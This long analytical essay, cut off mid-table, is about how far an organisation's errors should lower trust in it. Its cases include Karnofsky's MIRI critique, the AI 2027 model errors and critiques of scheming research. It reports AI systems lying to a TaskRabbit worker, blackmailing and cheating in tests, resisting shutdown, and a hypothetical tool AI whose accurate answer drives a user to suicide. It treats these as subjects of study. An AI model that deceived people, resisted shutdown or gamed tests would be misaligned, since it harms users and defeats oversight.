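An engineer's mistake on a personal blog is mainly evidence about that engineer, but a mistake in a report with the firm's name on it is also evidence about whoever should have checked it. Suppose 20 per cent of first drafts contain a basic error, and a careful reviewer catches four in five of these errors. Firms with careful reviewers then publish such an error in 4 per cent of their reports, and firms without reviewers in 20 per cent. Finding one in a report therefore multiplies the odds that the firm has no reviewers by five.

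The author's position in the firm also matters, because a founder who chooses the staff and the projects can build a mistaken belief into everything the firm does, while a trainee usually can't. If colleagues learn of the mistake and defend it, it can be attributed to the firm.

A firm's old mistakes are weaker evidence about its current work when its staff have changed, but the way it hires and checks its work can outlast the people who set it up. A new director gives the council a reason to hope for improvement, but evidence of it may take a year or two to appear.

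The council should also ask what it is paying for. A charity that hands out bed nets may have a badly argued leaflet, but the nets will still keep mosquitoes out. But if a charity mainly researches a danger and warns people about it, its arguments are a large part of what donors are paying for.

### Karnofsky's inference from unanswered objections

The Singularity Institute, now MIRI, was a charity of this second kind. Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which had mostly evaluated charities with measurable programmes abroad. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), he explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. He said he had to put a lot of weight on the general competence of its people, because they were not repeating something that had worked before.

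He asked readers to attribute the arguments only to him, although GiveWell stood behind the decision. He also promised to read up to 50,000 words of reply if the institute's executive director or most of its board endorsed them. The institute could therefore choose which statements he would judge it by.

Readers on LessWrong discussed the part about the organisation separately, in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*. Its first ground is the institute's weak arguments, from which Karnofsky reasons as follows:

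1. One of the institute's major goals was to make people aware of the risks from AI.
2. It had published an enormous amount of argument, and he had examined a very large proportion of it.
3. He had never seen a clear response to any of his three basic objections.

He concluded that this gap "speaks, in my view, to its general competence". That follows only if a competent organisation with this goal would have answered these particular objections.

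His first objection was to the institute's plan for a "Friendly" AI, a system far more capable than people, with goals that would be good for them. He put the chance of disaster from switching on such a system above 90 per cent, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked a formal argument for its safety. The programmers might have formalised the wrong values, or the system might have a flawed picture of the world that nobody noticed until it had made large changes. By the institute's own account, a small error would be catastrophic, and complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

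The second objection was that the institute had ignored the difference between tools and agents. Karnofsky called a program like Google Maps a tool, because it works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would make the same calculation and then carry out the action itself. He thought that a very capable AI could remain a tool, that this would be far safer, and that people could use it to study how to build a safe agent. Yet he had found almost nothing from the institute on why advanced AI would have to be an agent.

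Third, he thought the institute's scenario was much more specific than it appeared. The institute's theory would be useful only if AI jumped suddenly from narrow programs to something far beyond people. If narrower systems improved step by step, they might change the world so much that work done in 2012 would be of no use. He compared some of that work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He thought it over 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would end up seeming meaningless or unimportant.

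Karnofsky had several other complaints about the institute, and they are evidence of different things.

| Complaint | Details | What it is evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| Few impressive endorsements | The investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil supported the institute but seemed to disagree with its specific views | How the arguments struck capable outsiders |
| Few tests of its own abilities | It had no clear measures of success and had not aimed for achievements that outsiders could recognise | Whether it would notice its own mistakes |
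| Untested belief in its superior rationality | Good essays about reasoning no more show that the author reasons well than good essays about basketball show that the author can play | Overconfidence |
| Activities unrelated to its goals | Staff spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training | Management |
| Theft in 2009 | It lost $118,803 in a year when its budget was $541,080 | Hiring and financial controls |

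A donor has good reason to care that a charity lost more than a fifth of a year's budget to theft, but the theft has almost no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. The donor also shouldn't treat the six complaints as independent evidence of incompetence, because poor management at a small charity could easily lead to weak financial controls, vague goals and unclear writing all at once.

### The institute's replies

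Luke Muehlhauser, who had joined the institute in September 2011 and now ran it, saw a draft of the critique. He agreed that Karnofsky's complaints were generally either correct or things the institute had not answered in clear writing, and so conceded the third step of the inference. He attributed this to a shortage of money and people. Clear answers to hundreds of objections take a long time to write, and few people who can write them will accept a charity's salary. The institute had worked out many of its answers only in conversation.

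If the organisation had answers it hadn't written down, Karnofsky had found a failure to communicate, but not necessarily a failure to think. A reader outside the organisation can't tell whether an answer is unwritten or doesn't exist. Either failure is serious for an organisation that wants to raise awareness, but a donor who is paying for research should care much more about a failure to think.

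The shortage of money explains only some of the institute's problems. One LessWrong reader pointed out that many of its recent improvements had cost very little. Muehlhauser said he had solved most problems by reading expert advice, asking people who had solved the problem before, and doing what they said. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most said that nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

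Another reader applied this to AI, suggesting that if the institute had neglected basic books on running a charity, it might also have neglected the basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. A habit of not consulting experts could carry over from management to computer science, even though ignorance of management wouldn't. Yudkowsky's account points to a different fault. He said he had known he could not run the organisation, and that the people he hoped would run it had not managed to either.

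Yudkowsky answered the objection about tools at length, arguing in part that a tool can be dangerous too. Suppose someone asks a very capable AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI is designed to give whichever answer will prove most accurate. It might reply that the person will certainly die soon. If the person despairs and commits suicide, the disease is gone at no cost and the prediction was right. Asking the AI to explain its plans helps only if people can check the explanation, and often they couldn't, as with a claim about how a new protein would fold. He concluded that building a safe tool would require much the same specialists as building a safe agent.

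He also disputed Karnofsky's unstated premise that tools were the obvious solution. AI pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not seen them that way. Kurzweil favoured merging people with machines, and other researchers were each sure of something else. The institute could not have answered every proposal in advance, so its silence on this one was poor evidence of negligence.

This is a good reply to the second objection but a weaker one to the other two, because anyone who plans to build a Friendly AI should expect people to ask what happens if the plan contains a mistake and whether AI will really arrive in a sudden jump. Muehlhauser answered the question about mistakes by agreeing that the task was extremely hard and arguing that not trying would be worse. He said the danger did not depend on a sudden jump, because it was enough that machines would eventually do most tasks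 and that people did not know how to make them reliably do what people want. He thought the institute's emphasis on sudden jumps had misled many readers about this, which supports Karnofsky's complaint about its writing.

Neither side's view of tools has held up completely. The first widely used language models answered questions and left people to act on the answers, roughly as Karnofsky expected. But a systems administrator in the LessWrong comments had described automating his own work by writing a program that answers a question and then, once it does so reliably, letting it act with as little human input as possible. AI companies have since done much the same, and now sell agents built on those models. Karnofsky also hoped that people could easily see how a tool reached its conclusions, and this has mostly not happened.

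### What Karnofsky reversed and what he kept

By 2016 Karnofsky was leading Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had grown out of GiveWell, and considered AI risk an outstanding cause for donors. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he described how he came to this view. It was a personal statement, but he explained that the organisation deliberately gave a few individuals a lot of influence over its grants. His own errors therefore mattered more to its work than those of most staff.

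His clearest reversal was about the missing endorsements. In 2012 he had assumed that such an important subject must have experts somewhere, and that they had strong counterarguments but weren't bothering to engage. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's concerns or afraid of looking unserious, and had no concrete reasons to dismiss those concerns.

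In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead it received a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI researcher use his distinction between tools and agents. After a conference on the subject in early 2015, he decided that the strong hidden counterarguments did not exist. He now thought that no established field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly done more thinking about the issues than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

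This episode usefully tests the inference that a conclusion is false because an argument for it is weak. Karnofsky thought Bostrom's message was very similar to the institute's but "more clearly and carefully stated". If so, he was right in 2012 that the institute argued badly, but wrong to suspect that this was because no better case existed. The institute had tried for years to persuade people, yet Bostrom made the case better soon afterwards.

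He also became less confident about tools, though he still thought they had some potential. He thought reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, might make effective agents easier to build than effective tools. He no longer believed he should try to think more like people with impressive achievements, because they were often too busy to consider subjects outside their work.

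He did not withdraw his complaints about how MIRI was run, though he said it had improved its operations and addressed some of them. He still valued feedback loops, meaning repeated chances to try something, see the result and adjust, but no longer thought they were essential. This was partly because he had read about thinkers such as Jeremy Bentham, who reached conclusions far ahead of their time mainly by reasoning. He still considered it unwise to act on an idea just because it seemed logical and had no obvious flaws, and he thought much of the effective altruism movement gave feedback too little weight.

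Open Philanthropy's grants reflected this split between the danger MIRI warned about and MIRI itself. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000 while publishing strong reservations about the institute's technical research.

The document also corrects a mistake about the institute's views. Many supporters had told Karnofsky that the institute's goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success made it the best charity. For some time he thought this was his main disagreement with the institute, which had consistently rejected such arguments. An organisation can't control what its admirers say, and a critic who hears mostly from them may end up judging it by their mistakes.

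Karnofsky did not think he had been unreasonable in 2012. He recalled hearing the opposing arguments, considering whether he had bad motives, and changing his mind gradually as new evidence came in. This is his own assessment, and by then he lived with a colleague who had close ties to the movement, though he considered this a minor influence. But he named the predictions that had failed and the observations that changed his mind, so readers can check whether the change was justified.

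### The errors in the AI 2027 model

Critics have since examined AI forecasts in more technical detail. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story about the next few years by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and two others. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and quickly become far more capable than people. In one of the two endings, they kill everyone. The authors also published a model for forecasting when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the programming at an AI company better, faster and more cheaply than the best engineers.

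*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), published in June 2025, criticises the model in detail. Its pseudonymous writer, titotal, is a computational physicist who claims no expertise in AI, but the model was only about 300 lines of code, and checking it required more knowledge of modelling than of AI. Another writer had looked through the same code and missed most of the problems. That writer's post, *The practical value of flawed models*, highlights three of them.

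One concerns the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The authors gave a probability of about 40 per cent to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before. Such a curve reaches infinity within a few years, almost regardless of where it starts. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes a tenth less time. All the doublings together, however many there are, then take

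$$\frac{6}{1-0.9} = 60 \text{ months}$$

An AI that starts with a horizon of one hour would reach 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, after 45 months. One that starts at one minute would get there after 52 months. Starting sixty times lower adds only seven months, whereas it would add nearly three years if every doubling took six months. The predicted date therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve and little on present abilities.

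Another fault was in the model's second method, which estimated when AI would reach the top score on a set of research tasks called RE-Bench. The authors fitted a curve to past scores, but their simulation never used it and gave noticeably different dates. The third fault was that a curve they showed the public did not match the one in their simulation.

The last two faults are more informative about the organisation because nobody can defend a graph that shows a different curve from the one in the simulation, whereas people can reasonably disagree about whether progress will accelerate. The authors had asked more than 100 people for comments on the scenario, but reading a story and its appendices is evidently a much worse way to find such faults than running the code.

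### How the authors responded

*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* admits "a few outright errors" and some important limitations. It also shows how the results would have changed if every problem raised by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had been fixed. With Lifland's settings, the middle estimate from the first method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, nearly doubling the wait from the scenario's publication.

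In their reply, they thanked titotal but rejected most of the criticisms, along with the verdict that the model was "bad". They argued that the alternative to a model is intuition alone, and that intuition with a model is better. Lifland had earlier called their model the least bad one available, but titotal wanted a model to have a strong theoretical basis or a good fit to past data before anybody based decisions on it. It worried titotal most that people had made life decisions because of this one.

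Both positions are partly right. A stranger could find the mistakes only because the authors had published their code and not just a date. But about 40 per cent of the model's probability went to a curve they had chosen largely by judgement, so to that extent the result was their intuition expressed as numbers. Readers who couldn't follow the code may have taken the model for independent support. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* praises the substance of titotal's critique but says that it sometimes demands too close a fit to past data and didn't need the word "bad" in its title.

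An organisation's response to a correction is evidence about its reliability. In the earlier example, when the council discovered the missing dams, its trust in the engineers fell from 0.6 to 0.27. Suppose reliable firms publicly correct such an error 80 per cent of the time, and unreliable ones 30 per cent. Trust should then rise to about 0.50 if the firm corrects its report, and fall to about 0.10 if it refuses. A correction that nearly every firm would make is much weaker evidence. If the rates were 95 and 80 per cent, a correction would raise trust only to about 0.31.

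The AI Futures Project did fairly well by this standard. Lifland checked a draft of the critique for factual errors, and titotal found the authors open and helpful. At the end of 2025 they released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had, even though this was embarrassing for a project with 2027 in its name. This is good evidence of honesty but weaker evidence of competence, since people outside the organisation had to find the errors.

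### Grading the forecast separately

A forecast can be right even if the model behind it is broken. In early 2026 the authors graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. By their reckoning, the quantities they could measure had advanced at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. For example, the scenario predicted that AI agents would solve 85 per cent of a standard set of programming problems by the middle of 2025, but the best published scores that August were about 75 per cent.

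The scenario's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, it would arrive after about 35 months, in March 2028, well before the repaired model's date of November 2029. So the forecast may turn out more accurate than the calculation meant to support it, although this assumes that the pace stays the same.

The authors assessed their own predictions, and those for 2025 were the easiest, since they covered only the rest of that year. None of them tests the claims that made the scenario famous, such as that an AI would deceive its makers and escape their control. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland largely agreed with the interviewer that the authors had tried to get the most important points right, including the general shape of AI progress, while many of the specific events were individually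 unlikely. It would therefore be unfair to count every wrong detail against them, but if they decide only afterwards which points were important, they can hardly fail.

### A thousandfold error in *Empire of AI*

Mistakes by critics of AI companies deserve the same treatment. In *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical history of OpenAI and its industry, the journalist Karen Hao described a data centre that Google planned in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile. She wrote that it could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's population of about 88,000.

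In November 2025, Andy Masley, a blogger who ran an effective altruism group in Washington, challenged Hao's claim that Google's data centre could take a thousand times as much water as the district's residents used. Google's permit allowed it to take 169 litres a second, or about 166 litres a day for each resident. If that were a thousand times what residents used, each of them would be using less than a glass of water a day. The comparison had treated the district's figure as litres, but it was in cubic metres, and a cubic metre is 1,000 litres. With the right unit, the most Google could take was roughly equal to what the residents used. Masley thought the data centre would use about a fifth as much as they did, because data centres seldom take all the water they are allowed. Hao looked into the figure and published a correction the following month.

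Careful people sometimes confuse two units, and Hao corrected the error promptly. But the figure was so implausible that a quick calculation would have exposed it, and it went uncorrected through editing and six months of reviews. Like the errors in the AI 2027 model, it favoured the author's case, and someone who disagreed with that case found it. Readers should be more cautious about the book's other statistics, but they have much less reason to doubt its account of events inside OpenAI, which came from interviews with about 260 people.

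The correction was also weaker evidence than the AI Futures Project's. Almost any author would have had to change the number once Masley had published the arithmetic, and Hao could do so without giving up anything central to the book. Correcting the unit also did not resolve Masley's other complaints, such as that the book blurred the difference between water that data centres consume and water that they take and later return.

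It also doesn't settle whether residents were right to oppose the data centre. A plant that may take as much water as 88,000 people use is still a large user in a region that has had years of drought. In 2024, before the book came out, a Chilean court ordered the project's environmental effects to be reassessed, and Google said it would redesign the plant to use air cooling.

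## Whether flawed arguments have harmed the reputation of AI risk advocates

Advocates who warn about AI disagree over which kind of message damages their cause. In his Astral Codex Ten review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Scott Alexander describes two camps. One wants a moderate message that keeps academics, companies and officials willing to talk. The other, MIRI, thinks the public is tired of cautious messages and might respond to a blunt one. Alexander says each camp sincerely believes its own message and also thinks it is better public relations.

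People who fear that bad arguments have already harmed the cause usually run three claims together:

1. Experts who met the arguments found them weak.
2. The experts thought less of the advocates as a result.
3. The experts therefore took the risk less seriously.

An argument can be flawed without making people trust its advocates less, and people can lose trust in the advocates without dismissing AI risk. Karnofsky found the Singularity Institute's arguments weak in 2012 and trusted the institute less, but within a few years he was more worried about AI than before. A professor can also dismiss the whole subject because it sounds like a film, without having encountered any of the arguments.

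### Ratings and interviews from 2022

The most direct evidence on what experts thought of the arguments is several years old. For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) had about 28 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. The researchers rated from 1 to 7 how much they liked each introduction, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table ranks the introductions on each question, with a range where Gates and Burns didn't separate several of them.

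| Text | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt, posts on how AI changes as it grows | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vael Gates, talk on what AI researchers think about the risk | 2 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Sam Bowman, on why language researchers should engage with AI safety | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3 |
| John Schulman, on frequent arguments about alignment | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Stuart Russell, short essay on the danger of wrong goals | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
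| Paul Christiano, talk on alignment research | 6–7 | Not ranked | 4–7 |
| Ajeya Cotra, on why alignment could be hard | 6–7 | 6–7 | 4–7 |
| Joe Carlsmith, talk on AI that seeks power | 8 | 6–7 | 8 |

The researchers tended to prefer technical texts by people in their own field. In their comments, they often asked for empirical evidence and complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear. Effective altruists, by contrast, liked the three texts at the bottom of the table.

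This could mean that experts found the arguments weak, but it could also mean that they disliked the conclusion. As a reader pointed out to Gates and Burns, Cotra and Carlsmith were perhaps the most direct about existential risk, while some of the better-liked authors pressed it less. People rate arguments lower when they reject the conclusion, so the order in the table may partly reflect how alarming the texts were. The researchers also saw the authors' names and received the texts in a fixed order, and one of the two people running the survey had given the second most popular talk. With so few raters, small differences could easily be chance, such as the gap between Steinhardt's average of 5.7 and Gates's 5.4 on the question of liking.

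None of the eight texts came from Yudkowsky or anyone else at MIRI, and the three rating questions were about the texts, not their authors. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about whether experts trusted the advocates less.

Gates had also interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and presented them with two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and the second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. The researchers were split on both. Those who disagreed often said that ordinary development would solve the problem, that testing would reveal it, or that nobody would design a system with such goals.

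When Gates's team contacted the researchers again five or six months later, 51 per cent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. If earlier bad arguments had closed the researchers' minds, one conversation shouldn't have affected so many of them. But these are self-reports with no comparison group, and the researchers who reported a lasting effect may not have become more concerned about AI risk.

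The researchers who didn't want to work on alignment mostly said that they had other interests and skills, or that they would need to see examples of the problem in current systems. A poor opinion of the advocates was not among the main reasons they gave, though people may not volunteer that to an interviewer who clearly sympathizes with the advocates.

### Unfamiliarity as a rival explanation

Experts can't have found an argument weak if they never met it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people in AI how well they knew four ideas from the safety literature. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. It is central to the case for worrying about AI, yet 63 per cent had either never heard of it or only heard the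 name. Only 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it at all.)

People who knew the safety literature less well were also less worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from rejecting its premises.

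The correlations are weak, however. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. About ten respondents were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the study. They knew the terms and were very worried, so they may have produced part of the correlation. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger. Or an expert may have met one bad argument years ago, decided that the subject was silly and never learned its vocabulary. In that case, the flawed argument would have caused the unfamiliarity, and the two would not be competing explanations for the expert's view.

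Field also ran a small experiment in which respondents read one of four texts, chosen at random, and rated their agreement with nine statements before and after. The texts included Russell's essay, a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an ordinary news article that didn't mention existential risk. None of the texts changed opinions much, and the differences between them were too small to distinguish from chance. This is some evidence that a single overdramatic text does little harm, but only 87 people got that far, or about 22 per text, which is too few to detect a modest effect.

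One respondent distrusted a new argument because it resembled an old one. They wrote that a forecast in the reading "smells strongly of the same bullshit thinking that Kurzweil used in his books". Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI partly by extending the growth in computing power until it matched the brain. Someone who thinks he reasoned badly may see the same mistake in every later forecast that extends a trend, including a better one. Flawed arguments could do lasting harm to reputations in this way, but we can't tell from one comment how common it is.

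Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and those interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply. Even so, the answers don't suggest that experts had dismissed the subject. About 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43 per cent also thought people overstated those risks.

### What reviewers of the 2025 book concluded

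*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* brought Yudkowsky and Soares's case to a much wider audience, but several reviewers who took the danger seriously still criticised the argument. Clara Collier, who had followed the movement's internal debates for years, wrote in *More Was Possible*, her review for the magazine Asterisk, that the book was more accessible than the authors' earlier work but "significantly less coherent". She complained of examples that don't quite make sense and premises the authors never fully explain. Transformer's reviewer, in *Book Review*, thought the book should be a wake-up call and regretted that it was "such a chore to read".

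*I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a favorable response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for shifting between two claims. They often claim that everyone will die if someone builds superintelligent AI with techniques like today's, but at other times they state or imply that this would happen whatever the techniques. The response expresses a good deal of sympathy for the limited claim but says that every route from it to the broader one needs a doubtful extra step. Readers can correct for this overconfidence by applying the claim only to AI built with techniques like today's.

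Jakub Kraus also kept to the argument in his review for the legal website Lawfare, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025). *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, published in The Argument, opens by setting aside the author and the cultural moment, on the grounds that all that matters about such a claim is whether it is correct.

Yudkowsky's standing made at least one reader expect more of his book. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expresses disappointment that the founder of the field, with twenty years' experience, didn't explain clearly why so many experts were worried. The same book by an unknown author would have disappointed the reviewer less. But the reviewer took the subject seriously because many respected researchers had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and a poor book by Yudkowsky doesn't change that.

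Reviewers also criticised one another. *Contra Collier on IABIED* defended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and found Collier's review disappointing, but praised Alexander and the forecaster Peter Wildeford for disputing details without losing sight of the main question. So even a strong supporter of the book didn't treat all criticism of it as an attack on the cause.

Ordinary readers seem to have liked the book. According to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, it reached eighth place on Apple's non-fiction list and soon averaged 4.8 out of 5 on Amazon and 4.3 on Goodreads. Most people who buy and rate such a book are probably well disposed towards it, so these scores can't show how it affected undecided readers.

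### From bad arguments to "theology"

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, went furthest in judging Yudkowsky and Soares by the faults of their book. They open their essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by saying that their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world, so they have an obvious interest in whether the book is right. They say that its main chapter on why AI would have the wrong goals contains almost no empirical research. Instead, the chapter has a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company.

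Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence in their online appendix. They list cases in which AI systems blackmailed people in tests, cheated on programming tasks, praised Hitler or drove users into delusions, and say this is to be expected if training produces alien drives. Mechanize's founders answer that people do all of these things, so the list fits human drives better. They add that AI systems rarely behave this way.

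Barnett and colleagues also attack the book's comparison with evolution. Natural selection "trained" people to have children, but people ended up wanting ice cream and contraception, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to miss its target in a similar way. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can change only the genome, which contains little of what a brain later learns, whereas training an AI adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think a child's upbringing is a better comparison, since a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

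After judging the argument, the critics turn to Yudkowsky and Soares's track record, which bears directly on how far to trust them. They say the two failed to foresee language models, or how easily developers would make these models friendly, and have since insisted that their theory was compatible with every new observation. Finally, the critics call the pair's method "more theology than science", on the grounds that the two reason at length about all-powerful beings that don't exist and can't be tested.

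Their essay has weaknesses too. They call the theory untestable, but they also say that it most naturally predicts that people would by now have caught AIs plotting to kill everyone, which hasn't happened. The lack of such plots is evidence against the theory only if the theory predicts them, in which case it is testable. They may mean that its defenders switch between a version that makes this prediction and one that doesn't, but they would need to show this with quotations.

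They also compare AI systems to a colleague who brings home-made biscuits to the office. The colleague might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. Trusting the colleague is reasonable because people have long experience of colleagues, and very few turn out to be poisoners. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems more capable than people, and developers train their models to seem friendly, so a model's friendly manner is weaker evidence than the biscuits are.

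In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the essay, one commenter said that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, so its absence today shows little. When researchers do produce it in a test, critics dismiss the test as artificial. Another commenter thought that whether an AI's drives are alien hardly matters, because a person with superhuman powers and ordinary selfish wishes would also be dangerous. That is a good answer to the point about Hitler. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* reproduces the whole essay and marks alleged errors in the text, which takes longer than questioning the founders' motives but tells a reader more.

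The two sides disagree most deeply about whether people will get to correct their mistakes, and neither can settle that by finding a flaw in the other's parables. Mechanize's founders expect a long period in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but not others, as Microsoft can today, and they expect developers to learn from what goes wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares's supporters reply that fixing weak systems doesn't show that the same fixes would work on a system strong enough to defeat everyone, and that people will have only one attempt with such a system.

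In January 2026 a post called *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* made a similar complaint about both the book and *AI 2027*. It says that a good story can make a chain of events feel inevitable, and that the same story can usually support the opposite conclusion. In one of the book's parables, a king threatens to kill any alchemist who fails to turn lead into gold, along with the alchemist's whole village. The post takes the gold to mean superintelligent AI, which companies were promising and couldn't deliver, but Yudkowsky and Soares meant safe AI.

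A commenter on *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* objected that the post itself relies mostly on suspicion, since it cites two blog posts against *AI 2027* without saying what either found. The author conceded that studies with flawed methods can still reach correct conclusions, but maintained that effective altruists shouldn't spend large sums on claims that lack rigorous evidence. Another commenter replied that spending the money elsewhere is also a decision made under uncertainty. The flawed arguments did affect the author's view of AI risk work, but they may only have confirmed it, since the author had argued against such work before.

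### Standards in research on scheming

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from people whose job is to study AI risk. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its makers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. All twelve authors listed the UK government's AI Security Institute as their affiliation.

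A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and her trainers took this as a new phrase. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded and tallied every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim. He found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs, and that Nim often repeated signs for food until someone fed him. Funders abandoned the field after Terrace published his results.

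Summerfield and colleagues criticize scheming research for relying on anecdotes, often lacking control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing its results in exaggerated terms. In a famous anecdote, GPT-4 lied to a worker on the website TaskRabbit to get him to solve a test meant to keep bots out. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.

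In experiments on shutdown, researchers tell a model to finish its task at all costs, then tell it to let itself be switched off, and report that it sometimes resists. As a control, Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving a model equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavers just as much, the first experiment may have measured confusion over instructions rather than a wish to survive.

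They also say that most of the papers come from a small, close-knit group of people who expect very powerful AI soon, which creates a risk of groupthink. So these twelve experts did go from criticizing the research to doubting the people who did it. But they say they want better methods "precisely because" the risks deserve to be taken seriously.

A researcher who co-wrote four of the criticised papers welcomed the critique and agreed that claims about how often models misbehave need proper controls. He thought controls matter less when the aim is only to find one failure in a system that is supposed never to fail. He also rejected the suggestion that his team had "admitted" in supplementary material that its blackmail scenario was contrived, saying they had stated this prominently from the start.

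The critique also contains a slip. Summerfield and colleagues first report that models which had used a hint to answer a question mentioned it in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases. Later they write that models *failed* to mention it in 20 to 30 per cent of cases, which makes the behaviour look much rarer and helps their case. By the earlier standard for judging errors, a reversed percentage is weak evidence about anyone's reliability, and it does not affect the point about controls.

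### A withdrawn paper on ransomware

A paper about a more immediate danger lost credibility faster. In April 2025, two researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two employees of the company Safe Security published a working paper on ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) had its main finding in the subtitle, "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven". That September, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) repeated the exact figure, 80.83 per cent of some 2,800 incidents, as "comprehensive, real-world data".

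Kevin Beaumont, a security expert who tracks many ransomware groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and said it described almost every major group as using AI without giving evidence. The paper included Emotet, which he said hadn't existed for years. Marcus Hutchins, another security expert, said he had laughed at the title and laughed harder at the methodology. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reported that MIT Sloan had taken the paper down and promised an updated version.

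Michael Siegel, one of the paper's authors, replied that its main points were that criminals' use of AI was growing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies could prepare. These points are reasonable, but they aren't what the subtitle claimed, and if a way to measure that use still has to be found, the paper had no basis for reporting it to two decimal places. Because the authors made such a basic error in their own subject, it is reasonable to trust their next statistic less.

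The general conclusion held up. A year later, the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) called AI "a turning point for cybersecurity", a judgement that doesn't depend on the 80 per cent figure. Nobody seems to have measured whether the episode made security experts more dismissive of later warnings. The paper was also written by people outside the movement that warns of human extinction, so anyone who counts the episode against that movement is blaming it for somebody else's mistake.

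### How far trust in climate scientists fell

Nobody surveyed experts' trust in AI risk advocates before and after a well-known error, but pollsters happened to do something similar for climate science. In November 2009, someone posted online more than a thousand emails from the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit. Critics took phrases such as "hide the decline" as proof of fraud. Several inquiries found no fraud, although one concluded that the scientists had not been open enough with people who asked for their data.

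Two months later, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) admitted that its 2007 report was wrong to say that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035. The claim came from a campaign group's report, which had taken it from a magazine article, and the ice could not melt that fast. The IPCC's chairman had made matters worse shortly before by calling an Indian government study that contradicted the claim "voodoo science".

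Anthony Leiserowitz of Yale University and his colleagues had been asking Americans about climate change since before both events.

| Share of American adults who | Late 2008 | January 2010 | June 2010 |
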